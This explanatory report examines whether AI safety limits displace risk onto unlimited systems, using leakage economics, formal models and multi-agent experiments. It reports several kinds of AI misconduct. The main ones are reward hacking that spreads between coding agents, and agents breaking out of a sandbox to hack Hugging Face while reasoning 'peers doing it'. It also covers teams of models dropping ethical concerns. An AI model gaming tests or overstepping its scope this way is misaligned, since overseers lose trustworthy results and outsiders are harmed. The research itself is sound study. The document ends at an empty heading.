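# Do limits on single AI systems hold when other systems are unlimited?

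## Limits, connected systems and how displacement is measured

Safety limits on AI usually apply to some systems but not others. A limit is a binding restriction on what an AI system may do, how capable it may become or who may use it, and it can cover one model, one company or one country. The question is whether a partial limit lowers total risk or just moves the risk to a connected system that has no limit.

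In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model with very strong hacking skills, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights (the trained parameters) of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download, run and change it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two models on three simulated computer networks and found them about equally good at attacking (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

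Defenders had about five months with Mythos 5 before an open equivalent appeared, so the equivalent's arrival does not show that Anthropic's restriction achieved nothing. The tests also do not show that Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro because Anthropic held Mythos 5 back, so they do not establish displacement. In the strict sense, displacement means that a limit causes the restricted activity, or its risk, to increase outside the limit. A rival that would have caught up anyway reduces how long a limit is useful, but that is a different failure and calls for a different remedy.

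Some limits apply to both a model and its users, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, which uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Approved organisations get Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

A limit can also apply to a whole developer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the security of its research systems. The pause did not apply to other developers. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

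The European Union's AI Act sets limits across a jurisdiction. In the United Nations University essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, counts the Act among the most comprehensive frameworks so far and contrasts it with the more flexible approach of the United States.

In practice, a limit on an AI system can reach further than its terms require. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so,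 objected that the capability in dispute was "widely available from other models". If that was true, the order removed one supplier but left the capability available from others.

### Carbon leakage and shadow banking

The problem of partial limits arose in climate policy and bank regulation long before it arose in AI, and most discussions of displacement use ideas from one of those two fields.

Carbon leakage is the increase in greenhouse gas emissions abroad that follows a climate measure at home. The systematic review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026) explains that it arises because some countries have stricter rules than others, so firms in different places face different carbon costs. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, describes two channels. In the competitiveness channel, a carbon price raises production costs at home, and polluting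 firms relocate or their foreign rivals produce more. In the fuel price channel, which can operate even if no factory relocates, lower demand at home pushes down the world price of coal, oil and gas, and other countries burn more of them.

A shadow bank is a lender that does what banks do but outside bank regulation. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, gave an early official definition in *Shadow Banking* (2011), after the financial crisis had brought the term into wide use. A later release, FSB (2017), applied the term to credit that passes through firms standing wholly or partly outside ordinary banking. If regulators make a loan expensive for banks to hold, a nonbank lender may make the loan instead.

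According to FSB figures, the nonbank sector held 51.0% of global financial assets at the end of 2024 and grew 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks. But the total includes pension funds and insurers as well as lenders, and growth alone doesn't measure how much business left banks because of the rules.

Carbon and banking are useful cases because both offer years of data on limits that applied to some firms but not to their competitors. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, whereas a bad loan hurts whoever has ties to the lender.

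### How a limit can fail

The most familiar way a limit fails is that the activity moves to another system or country. A user refused by one model tries another, or a company that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome trains its models elsewhere. Marwala's essay for United Nations University warns of this but offers no data on how often it happens. OpenAI has given a similar warning about "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of choosing a location for its lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning and disputes its premise that a country must give up safety rules to keep its speed. The warning is weak evidence by itself, because a company that would have to obey the rules has reason to overstate the danger.

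Activity can also move without crossing a border. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists other ways firms adapt to regulation: they shift functions to another organisation, push risk onto their customers, or replace a regulated practice with a related but less visible one. The evidence on displacement comes from carbon markets, bank lending, the places where AI companies train and sell their models, and what rivals did when one developer held back.

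Capability can also pass from a limited system to an unlimited one without users switching systems. One way is distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs and acquires some of its ability. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and warns that near-frontier abilities could spread this way without the safeguards. Fable 5 therefore also has a classifier for distillation. Published research also transfers capability between systems.

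The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a restriction can keep a capability scarce. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026. Neither figure shows how much of the open-weight models' progress came from copying and how much from independent work. Separating the two would require studies of distillation and of what open-weight developers can do without it.

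Limits in one place can also have good effects elsewhere. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, notes that constraints in one region may change the technology that other regions choose, through a "spillover of learning". If the constraints lead to cheaper solar panels, for example, emissions fall in both regions. Similarly, a safety technique developed under limits would reduce risk elsewhere if an unlimited AI developer copied it.

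The remaining failure is that risk created by outside systems can reach systems that are under limits. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Hugging Face could still have been hacked however strictly it limited its own models. The incident is evidence that risk can spread between connected systems, but it isn't evidence about displacement, because no limit had pushed the risk elsewhere.

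Banks have the same exposure through their balance sheets. FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) identifies the main ties: nonbanks place deposits with banks, banks lend to nonbanks, and investment funds, insurers and pension funds hold securities that banks issue. A rule that pushes risky loans off a bank's books may therefore leave the bank exposed to the lender that takes them on. For AI, the evidence on whether displaced risk returns comes mainly from formal models and experiments in which researchers connect several AI agents.

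These failures can make one another worse. Once an unlimited model has caught up with a limited one, users who are refused by the limited model can switch to the unlimited one and do more damage with it.

### The leakage rate

Climate economists measure displacement as a ratio, the leakage rate. The IPCC defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. With risk in place of emissions:

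L = (rise in risk outside the limit) ÷ (reduction in risk inside it)

Net reduction = (1 − L) × (reduction inside)

At L = 0, the limit's full reduction in risk remains. At L = 1 (100%), an equal rise in risk outside cancels the reduction. Above 1, the limit increases total risk, because it adds more outside than it removes inside. L can also be negative, when the limit leads outsiders to become safer.

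It helps to split L into two parts. Suppose a limit suppresses Q units of some activity, such as requests for help with hacking, and each unit carried a risk of h. The reduction inside is Q × h. Now let a share d of the activity reappear outside, where each unit is r times as risky as the average unit that the limit suppressed. The rise outside is (d × Q) × (r × h). Dividing the rise by the reduction cancels Q and h, and leaves

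L = d × r

The carbon literature has a close precedent. In *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, the economists Fowlie and Reguant express leakage as the product of a foreign industry's emissions rate, its output, and the responsiveness of that output to domestic policy costs. Multiplying the last two terms gives the extra production abroad, which corresponds to d × Q. The emissions rate corresponds to r × h. Their result is a quantity of emissions, which can be divided by the domestic reduction to give a leakage rate.

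If a limit removes 100 units of risk inside, with d = 0.14 and r = 1, then 14 units reappear outside and 86% of the gain remains. With d = 0.5 and r = 3, half of the activity moves to a place where it is three times as dangerous, which adds 150 units outside and raises total risk by 50. The limit breaks even when r = 1 ÷ d, so the outside has to be about seven times as risky to cancel the gain when 14% of the activity moves, but only twice as risky when half of it moves.

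For carbon, r is fairly easy to estimate. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, it is 1, because the damage is the same wherever the gas is emitted. Per tonne of steel, it is the ratio of the foreign mill's emissions to the domestic mill's. AI has no comparable basis for estimating r. An unlimited model may lack monitoring as well as refusals, and the people who seek it out may be the most dangerous of those the limit turned away.

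That last point can make a small d very misleading. In an invented example, a safeguard blocks 100 requests, of which 90 are harmless and 10 come from attackers who account for all the risk. The harmless users accept a weaker answer and stay, while eight of the attackers switch to an unlimited model that serves them equally well. Only 8% of the activity has moved, but each request that moved is ten times as risky as the average blocked one, so L = 0.08 × 10 = 80%. This pattern is plausible wherever a safeguard catches many innocent requests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5 catch some.

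The formula assumes that harms add up, so that two half-sized risks equal one whole one. This fits carbon better than a catastrophe that a single system could cause. The formula also assumes that no common cap covers both sides. Pirlot points out that when a binding cap covers a whole region's emissions, displaced emissions stay within the cap and cannot make the region miss its target. However, an extra cut by one member then lets the others emit more and may leave the total unchanged, which economists call the waterbed effect. AI has no common cap, so displaced risk adds to the total.

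### Why displacement is hard to measure

Both d and r compare what happened with what would have happened without the limit, which nobody can observe. Measuring them for Kimi K3.1 Pro would require knowing how good the model would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to everyone without safeguards. It might have been just as good, or even arrived sooner, since an unrestricted Mythos 5 would have given competitors more to distil. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss both possibilities and attribute all of Moonshot's progress to the restriction. The gap that AISI tracks had already narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026.

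Carbon economists struggle to measure displacement even with far better data. They need to know the emissions of the foreign plants that would expand in response to a policy, but Fowlie and Reguant note that regulators often have only national averages or use domestic figures instead. Estimates of how far production shifts also depend heavily on method. Fowlie, Reguant and Stephen Ryan ran close to 200 plausible versions of their statistical model and found that the direction of the effect was stable but its size varied. For ethyl alcohol, their estimates of how strongly imports respond to domestic costs lay mostly between 2.83 and 5.25, while another team, using differences in trade costs, estimated 14.31.

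Ex-post studies, which use data from after a policy began, have found limited evidence of carbon leakage, but ex-ante studies, which simulate stricter policies in a model, predict that it would occur. Pirlot suggests that these findings are compatible because the policies so far may have been too weak to drive anyone away. Similarly, the effects of a two-week pause at one AI company are weak evidence of what a two-year pause would do.

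People still assert displacement with confidence, often to avoid a limit. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, warns that vague claims of leakage can justify many policies, some of which have little to do with the climate. Courts have been more skeptical. In 2019 a mining company in New South Wales argued that blocking its coal mine could raise global emissions by sending the mining abroad, and lost. A year earlier the Dutch government had told the Court of Appeal in The Hague that leakage justified a modest climate target. The court rejected the argument because the government had not substantiated its claim that leakage would occur.

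## What formal models predict when only some systems are limited

Formal models are useful for working out what must be true for a limit on some systems to fail. Such a model would not have helped the Dutch government in court, because it contains no measurements of what polluters did. Some models treat AI agents or computers as parts that somebody joins together, and others treat companies and banks as players who change their behaviour in response to a new rule.

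### Safe agents that are unsafe together

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, to carry out tasks. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that agents may be unsafe as a group even if each one passes when tested alone.

The proof treats an agent as a set of capabilities plus a list of rules for which capabilities together produce others. The agent's closure, written cl, is the set of everything it can reach by starting with the capabilities it has, applying the rules, and adding the results, repeatedly, until nothing new appears. An agent is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

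The smallest case needs three capabilities and one rule. Take a company that has promised its staff an anonymous survey:

- u₁ is reading the survey answers, each of which carries a job title.
- u₂ is reading the staff directory, which lists names and job titles.
- f, which the company forbids, is knowing who gave which answer.

The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. One agent holds u₁ and another holds u₂, so

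cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent passes its test because it lacks something the rule requires. Once the agents pool what they have, the rule applies and the survey is no longer anonymous. Nobody has tampered with either agent, and a more careful test of either one alone would still find no problem.

A common way to map capabilities would miss this. Such a map has an arrow from one capability to another whenever the first is enough to get the second. An arrow from the survey to the names would be wrong, because the answers alone don't identify anybody. An arrow from the directory would also be wrong. Without these arrows, the map has no route to f. On this kind of map, a group can reach only what some member could reach alone, so testing the members separately would be enough. The mapmaker could add an artificial point for "survey and directory together",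 but Spera notes that this point isn't a real capability of the system. Somebody would also have to notice the dangerous combination before adding the point.

Testing agents in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. If a forbidden goal needs three capabilities and three agents hold one each, every pair passes. Spera's test instead checks the whole group against a list of the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. The group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of those combinations. The check is quick once the list exists, but compiling the list is hard in general because deciding whether a given combination belongs on it is coNP-complete, meaning no known method stays fast on all large cases. The test also requires knowing what every member of the group can do. A developer may know that about its own agents, but not about an unlimited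 model that a customer runs beside them.

In the model, taking a capability away from only one agent never makes the group less safe, because every subset of a safe set is also safe. The model doesn't include reactions to a limit, so displacement cannot occur in it. But if a third agent can also read the survey, barring the first agent from it leaves the group as dangerous as before. A limit helps only if it removes something that no other connected system can supply. Anthropic made this kind of argument about the US order of June 2026 when it complained that other models already offered the capability in dispute.

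The theorem does not show how often real tasks have this form. Spera looked for joint requirements in 900 records of tasks that use several software tools, taken from the public collections ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one in 42.6% of the records. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the joint requirements, and two people checked a tenth of the records. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections but had no results when the paper came out.

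These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about dangerous ones. The theorem matters in practice only if a harmful goal requires several capabilities, no single agent has them all, and the agents that have them pool them. The 42.6% rate of joint requirements in everyday tool use makes the first condition plausible, but it is not evidence for or against the other two.

### An older result from computer security

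Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. A related problem arose in the 1980s, when computer scientists were designing machines that people with different security clearances could share. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property called noninterference, which means that nothing users with high clearance do changes what users with low clearance see. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough studied a version for machines whose behaviour is partly random. He found that two machines could each have the property but lose it when connected.

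In an example similar to McCullough's, two machines receive secret messages and also send secret messages at random. At some point both stop counting, and each publicly announces whether its total number of secret messages, incoming and outgoing, is odd or even. A single machine's announcement reveals nothing about how many messages it received, because an observer cannot tell how many it sent. An extra incoming message would change the total from odd to even, but an extra outgoing one would change it back.

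The two machines can be connected so that each sends all its secret messages to the other, while outside users can send secret messages only to machine A. Every message between the machines then adds one to both totals, so the totals differ only by the number of messages from outside. If machine A outputs "odd" and machine B outputs "even", any member of the public can conclude that someone with high clearance has sent A a message. Random messages hid this when A was on its own, but now they are counted in both totals and cancel out.

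McCullough's remedy was restrictiveness, a property that is harder for a single machine to satisfy but still holds when machines that have it are connected. In the 1990s John McLean, and separately Aris Zakinthinos and Stewart Lee, worked out which security properties hold under which kinds of connection. Loops were especially troublesome. In the example, breaking the loop is enough to prevent the leak. If B sends its secret messages to the outside world instead of back to A, B's count again contains a random number that A's doesn't, so comparing the announcements reveals nothing.

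Breaking the loop would not protect the staff survey, because sending the answers to the agent with the directory takes only a single one-way message. The company could block that message, or it could adopt a stricter standard like McCullough's remedy and bar every agent from reading answers with job titles attached. The stricter standard would also prevent harmless uses, such as comparing morale across departments. It would work only if it covered every agent with access to the survey, which a partial limit does not.

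### A safety floor for one firm in the chain

Unlike the agents in these proofs, companies respond to rules. A firm that sells software for summarising doctors' notes will probably adapt a general-purpose AI model from a large developer rather than train its own, so the safety of the product depends on both companies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examine what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for one of the two. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*).

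The simplest version of the model has one upstream developer, one downstream firm and a single choice for each, how much to spend on safety. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The upstream developer brings the model to safety level x, at a cost of x².
3. The downstream firm raises it from x to a final level y, at a cost of (y − x)².
4. The product earns revenue equal to y, and the firms split it. An even split keeps the arithmetic simple.

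Upstream profit = y/2 − x²

Downstream profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Either firm can walk away, in which case there is no product and both earn nothing. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Revenue in this version depends only on safety, which is what customers pay for.

Without a rule, the downstream firm adds safety until the cost of another unit, 2(y − x), equals the 1/2 it earns from that unit, so it adds 1/4. The upstream developer foresees this and faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 1/4. Final safety is 1/2, and each firm makes a profit of 3/16, or about 0.188.

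Suppose the regulator now requires the downstream firm to deliver a final level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds at 0.50. The upstream developer now knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from. If the developer contributes nothing, the downstream firm must spend 0.240 to supply all 0.49 itself. Its revenue is 0.245, so it keeps a profit of about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. The developer collects 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.188 it made before. It therefore stops spending on safety, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

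A drop of 0.01 is small, but a lower floor can cause a larger one. The developer gains by withdrawing whenever its half of the revenue at the floor exceeds 3/16, which happens at any floor above 3/8. A floor of 0.38 reduces final safety to 0.38, about a quarter below the level with no rule. Floors under 3/8 have no effect, and floors of 1/2 or more cannot reduce safety because they require the finished product to be at least as safe as it would be with no rule.

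This result can also be expressed as a leakage rate. With a floor of 0.38, the downstream firm's contribution rises by 0.13 and the upstream developer's falls by 0.25, so leakage is 0.25 ÷ 0.13, or about 190%. With a floor of 0.49, it is about 104%. The leakage consists entirely of safety work that the firm outside the limit stops doing, with no customers switching products or companies moving abroad.

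The next table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several rules, again with revenue split evenly.

| Rule | Upstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Upstream floor of 0.10, downstream floor of 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
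| Upstream floor of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.50, downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Setting floors for both firms can still lower final safety if the upstream developer's floor is very low. With floors of 0.10 for the developer and 0.45 for the downstream firm, the developer cuts its contribution to the legal minimum and final safety falls. A floor on the developer alone never lowers final safety in this model, though it costs the developer money.

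A strict floor of 1 on the downstream firm alone produces as much safety as strict floors on both firms. This qualifies the paper's conclusion, as reported by Yildirim, that real safety requires strict rules for model developers. In the simple game, the upstream floor mostly changes which firm pays for safety. Without it, the developer does only enough to keep the downstream firm in the market, and takes all the profit. Any unexpected cost would then push the downstream firm out. With floors on both, each firm earns 0.250, more than either earns with no rule.

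The two companies need a regulator to make them richer because a private agreement to contribute 0.50 each would not hold. The downstream firm moves last, and once the developer has spent its share, the downstream firm does better by adding only 0.25. Its profit rises from 0.250 to 0.313, while the developer is left with 0.125, less than it would earn without the agreement. The developer expects this, so it won't sign. A regulatory floor that binds both firms makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

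The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In a fuller version of the model, where firms choose performance as well as safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream floor backfires whenever costs are quadratic and improving both qualities together is not too expensive. They also let the firms renegotiate the revenue split after learning of the rule, and found that backfiring occurred under all three standard bargaining theories they tried.

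Other assumptions matter more. If customers pay nothing for safety, firms provide none without a rule, so a safety floor cannot make things worse. Backfiring is therefore most plausible for faults that buyers notice, such as errors in a patient's notes. It is less plausible for harm to outsiders, such as help with hacking, where the market does little to reward safety. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation.

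In the game, a unit of safety is also worth the same whichever firm supplies it. Laufer doubts that this holds in practice, writing in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a downstream company cannot easily find vulnerabilities it inherits from the base model. If so, a product could pass the downstream test and still be less safe than its score suggests. Laufer and colleagues also note that adapting a model can weaken its existing safeguards, whereas the downstream firm in their game can only add safety.

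One developer usually supplies many firms. If a safety floor for medical software led the developer to do less safety work on its base model, law firms and banks with no floor of their own would also get a less safe base model. That would be displacement onto unlimited systems. The size of this effect is unknown, and Laufer is clear that the formal model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's AI Act, for example, differs from the downstream-only rule that backfires in the theory because it puts duties on both general-purpose developers and the companies that build on their models.

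### Bank capital rules with a way around them

In the AI supply-chain model, the product reaches customers only through the regulated firm. Banks, by contrast, can sometimes get around their rules, which changes the advice to the regulator.

A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Owners usually prefer to borrow more than is good for society. *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015) attributes this to people's use of bank deposits to make payments. When a bank fails, its depositors and the people they trade with suffer losses that the owners don't bear. If banks couldn't avoid the rule, the regulator would raise the requirement until the benefit of fewer failures no longer justified the cost. Plantin first works out the best rule for this case, using a two-period model without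 shadow banks (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2022).

Plantin then allows banks to bypass the requirement through a shadow banking sector that the regulator cannot observe. The tighter the requirement, the more a bank saves by moving risk there, so the shadow sector grows. Its debts to savers may be as money-like as deposits. If enough risk moves, the total risk to holders of such claims, across banks and shadow banks, can be higher than before the regulator acted.

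An invented example shows why the best rule changes. Say that 100 loans carry 10 units of risk when there is no capital rule. A moderate rule cuts this to 8 and is too mild to be worth avoiding. A strict rule would cut it to 6 if every loan stayed in a bank. Instead, 30 of the loans move to shadow banks, where each carries 0.15 units of risk, compared with 0.06 in a bank under the strict rule. Total risk is then

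70 × 0.06 + 30 × 0.15 = 8.7

The strict rule is still better than no rule, but it is now worse than the moderate one. If 50 loans moved, the total would be 10.5, and the strict rule would be worse than doing nothing. A regulator who looked only at the banks would see their risk per loan fall to 0.06 in both cases and think the policy had worked.

In Plantin's model, it may therefore be best to relax the capital requirement until trade in the shadow sector dries up. The sector's opacity helps explain how this could happen. Buyers cannot tell good loans from bad ones, so they worry that a bank is selling because it knows its loans are bad. A strict capital requirement gives banks a reason to sell even good loans, which reassures buyers and keeps the market going. When the regulator relaxes the requirement, that reason weakens and buyers become more suspicious. They offer less, banks with good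 loans keep them, and the market can shrink sharply.

This argument supports relaxing the rule in some cases, but it doesn't establish that any real requirement is too high. A larger shadow sector doesn't necessarily make the financial system riskier, because total risk also depends on how much safer the banks become and how risky the outside lenders are. The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that tighter requirements may well expand shadow banking but that their overall effect on the system's risk is less clear. Measurements of how much lending moved after real rule changes can help show whether tighter requirements expand shadow banking.

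### Which assumptions drive the results

Laufer and colleagues warn against weak rules, while Plantin warns against strict ones, because their economic models differ in whether people can avoid the limited party. The supply-chain model of Laufer and colleagues fits a hospital that may buy only approved software, where a strict enough minimum safety standard determines how safe its purchases are. Plantin's model is closer to the case of a hacker choosing between a guarded model and an open-weight one, where making the guarded model stricter gives more people a reason to stop using it.

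Whether a limit holds or leads to a bypass can depend on how strict it is. In the simple supply-chain game, no division of the work is profitable once the downstream floor exceeds 2, so both firms abandon the product. The model ends there, with no product and no profit. But a real hospital might then let its doctors paste their notes into an ordinary chatbot, in which case the floor would have created the kind of bypass that worries Plantin.

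Plantin's remedy also depends on a feature that AI may lack. A shadow banking market needs a continuing supply of willing buyers, so a regulator can shrink it by making it less useful. An open-weight model remains available even if people stop using it. If a guarded model became more permissive, some users might return to it, but the people who posed the greatest danger could still use the published weights.

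All these models assume that the systems are connected. Spera's agents pool everything they hold, the upstream developer knows exactly what its customer must do, and banks have a way into the shadow sector. Without that connection, the bad results disappear: the survey stays anonymous, the developer cannot exploit its customer's duty, and the strict capital rule cuts risk to 6. None of the models includes rivalry between countries, which a separate literature covers.

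The pooling assumption is the easiest of these to test directly, because researchers can put several AI agents together and watch what they do. Spera's closure contains everything a group could reach if it shared all its capabilities perfectly. Real agents may not notice that their capabilities can be combined, or may refuse to share them. They may also pick up bad habits from one another, which a model of fixed capabilities leaves out.

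## Experiments with connected AI systems

Coding agents often work in teams and read one another's code, so a shortcut that one agent finds can spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that seldom cheat alone will cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before starting it. The agent total counts each model session that submits work once per round. More than four in five of these agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

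Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. An automatic check accepted code that passed the tests and rejected everything else. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round.

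When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated once it contained a cheat that had been accepted.

Many agents still cheated after the cheat was rejected. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record had marked as rejected from the start. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway. This is probably because a rejected cheat stays where other agents can read it and is the only visible code that passes the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop other agents from copying them.

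Whether agents cheat depends on approval as well as on having something to copy. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When lone agents saw that statement and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the statement, 4 cheated. Some of the apparent peer influence therefore comes from telling agents how the grading works.

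Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single problem.

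Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%).

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents from an investigation by the evaluator METR. The agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is one line from one agent, and a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour.

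### Groups that settle on the opposite view

Großmann argues that individually aligned agents can form misaligned groups, and cites several studies in support. Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment differently, and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

The simplest definition comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. For them, an aligned agent is one that follows its own default opinion. They gave 50 copies of a model one of two opinions each, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the choices:

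P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. The group's current position, m, runs from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

Take invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.2, a mild leaning towards the first opinion. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If everyone else supports the second, it picks the first only 4% of the time. A group that starts out unanimous for the second opinion therefore stays about 94% in favour of it, even though every member leans the other way. A stronger leaning of h = 0.3 would be enough for the group to drift back. In general, a group can get stuck when β is above 1 and the leaning is smaller than

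√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β = 2.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for the ChatGPT model. But on renewable energy, groups of Gemma agents returned to their default from every starting point. Conformity can also strengthen a default. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group that starts evenly split ends up about 99% in favour of the first opinion, compared with the 69% at which each agent began.

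These were small or older models choosing from a bare list of opinions, so the percentages may not apply to agents that can check facts or argue. The number of agents also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that in a simple coordination game, interaction could amplify a model's biases, override them or create new ones, and that the effect did not grow steadily with group size. A test on a small group may therefore poorly predict how a large one behaves.

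### Teams of models trained on a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a published set of principles called a constitution. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting proposals based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects: a news recommender and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

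With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals than single agents and worse on ethics. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents also refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores. The transcripts suggest that the way managers divided up the work also contributed, since an agent preparing financial projections had no reason to think about who might get hurt. When some agents did raise concerns, their colleagues ignored them and dropped them from later emails.

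With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the drop in ethics scores from working as a team shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent drop, but we can infer little about teamwork from this, because one scored poorly on ethics even alone and the other struggled to send emails in the right format.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the two software tasks, using teams of one project manager and eight coders. The most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the largest gap between team and solo results on the sepsis task. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by its teams than for programs it wrote alone. On the news recommender, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. Each task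 had two goals that could not both be met, so these scores measure which goal a team sacrificed.

In the sepsis task, the main explanation was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was weaker in the news recommender task.

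In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system and appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. The remedy brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents and did nearly as well on the recommender for every model but one. Group chat and ordinary code review were unreliable.

### Does team structure matter more than alignment?

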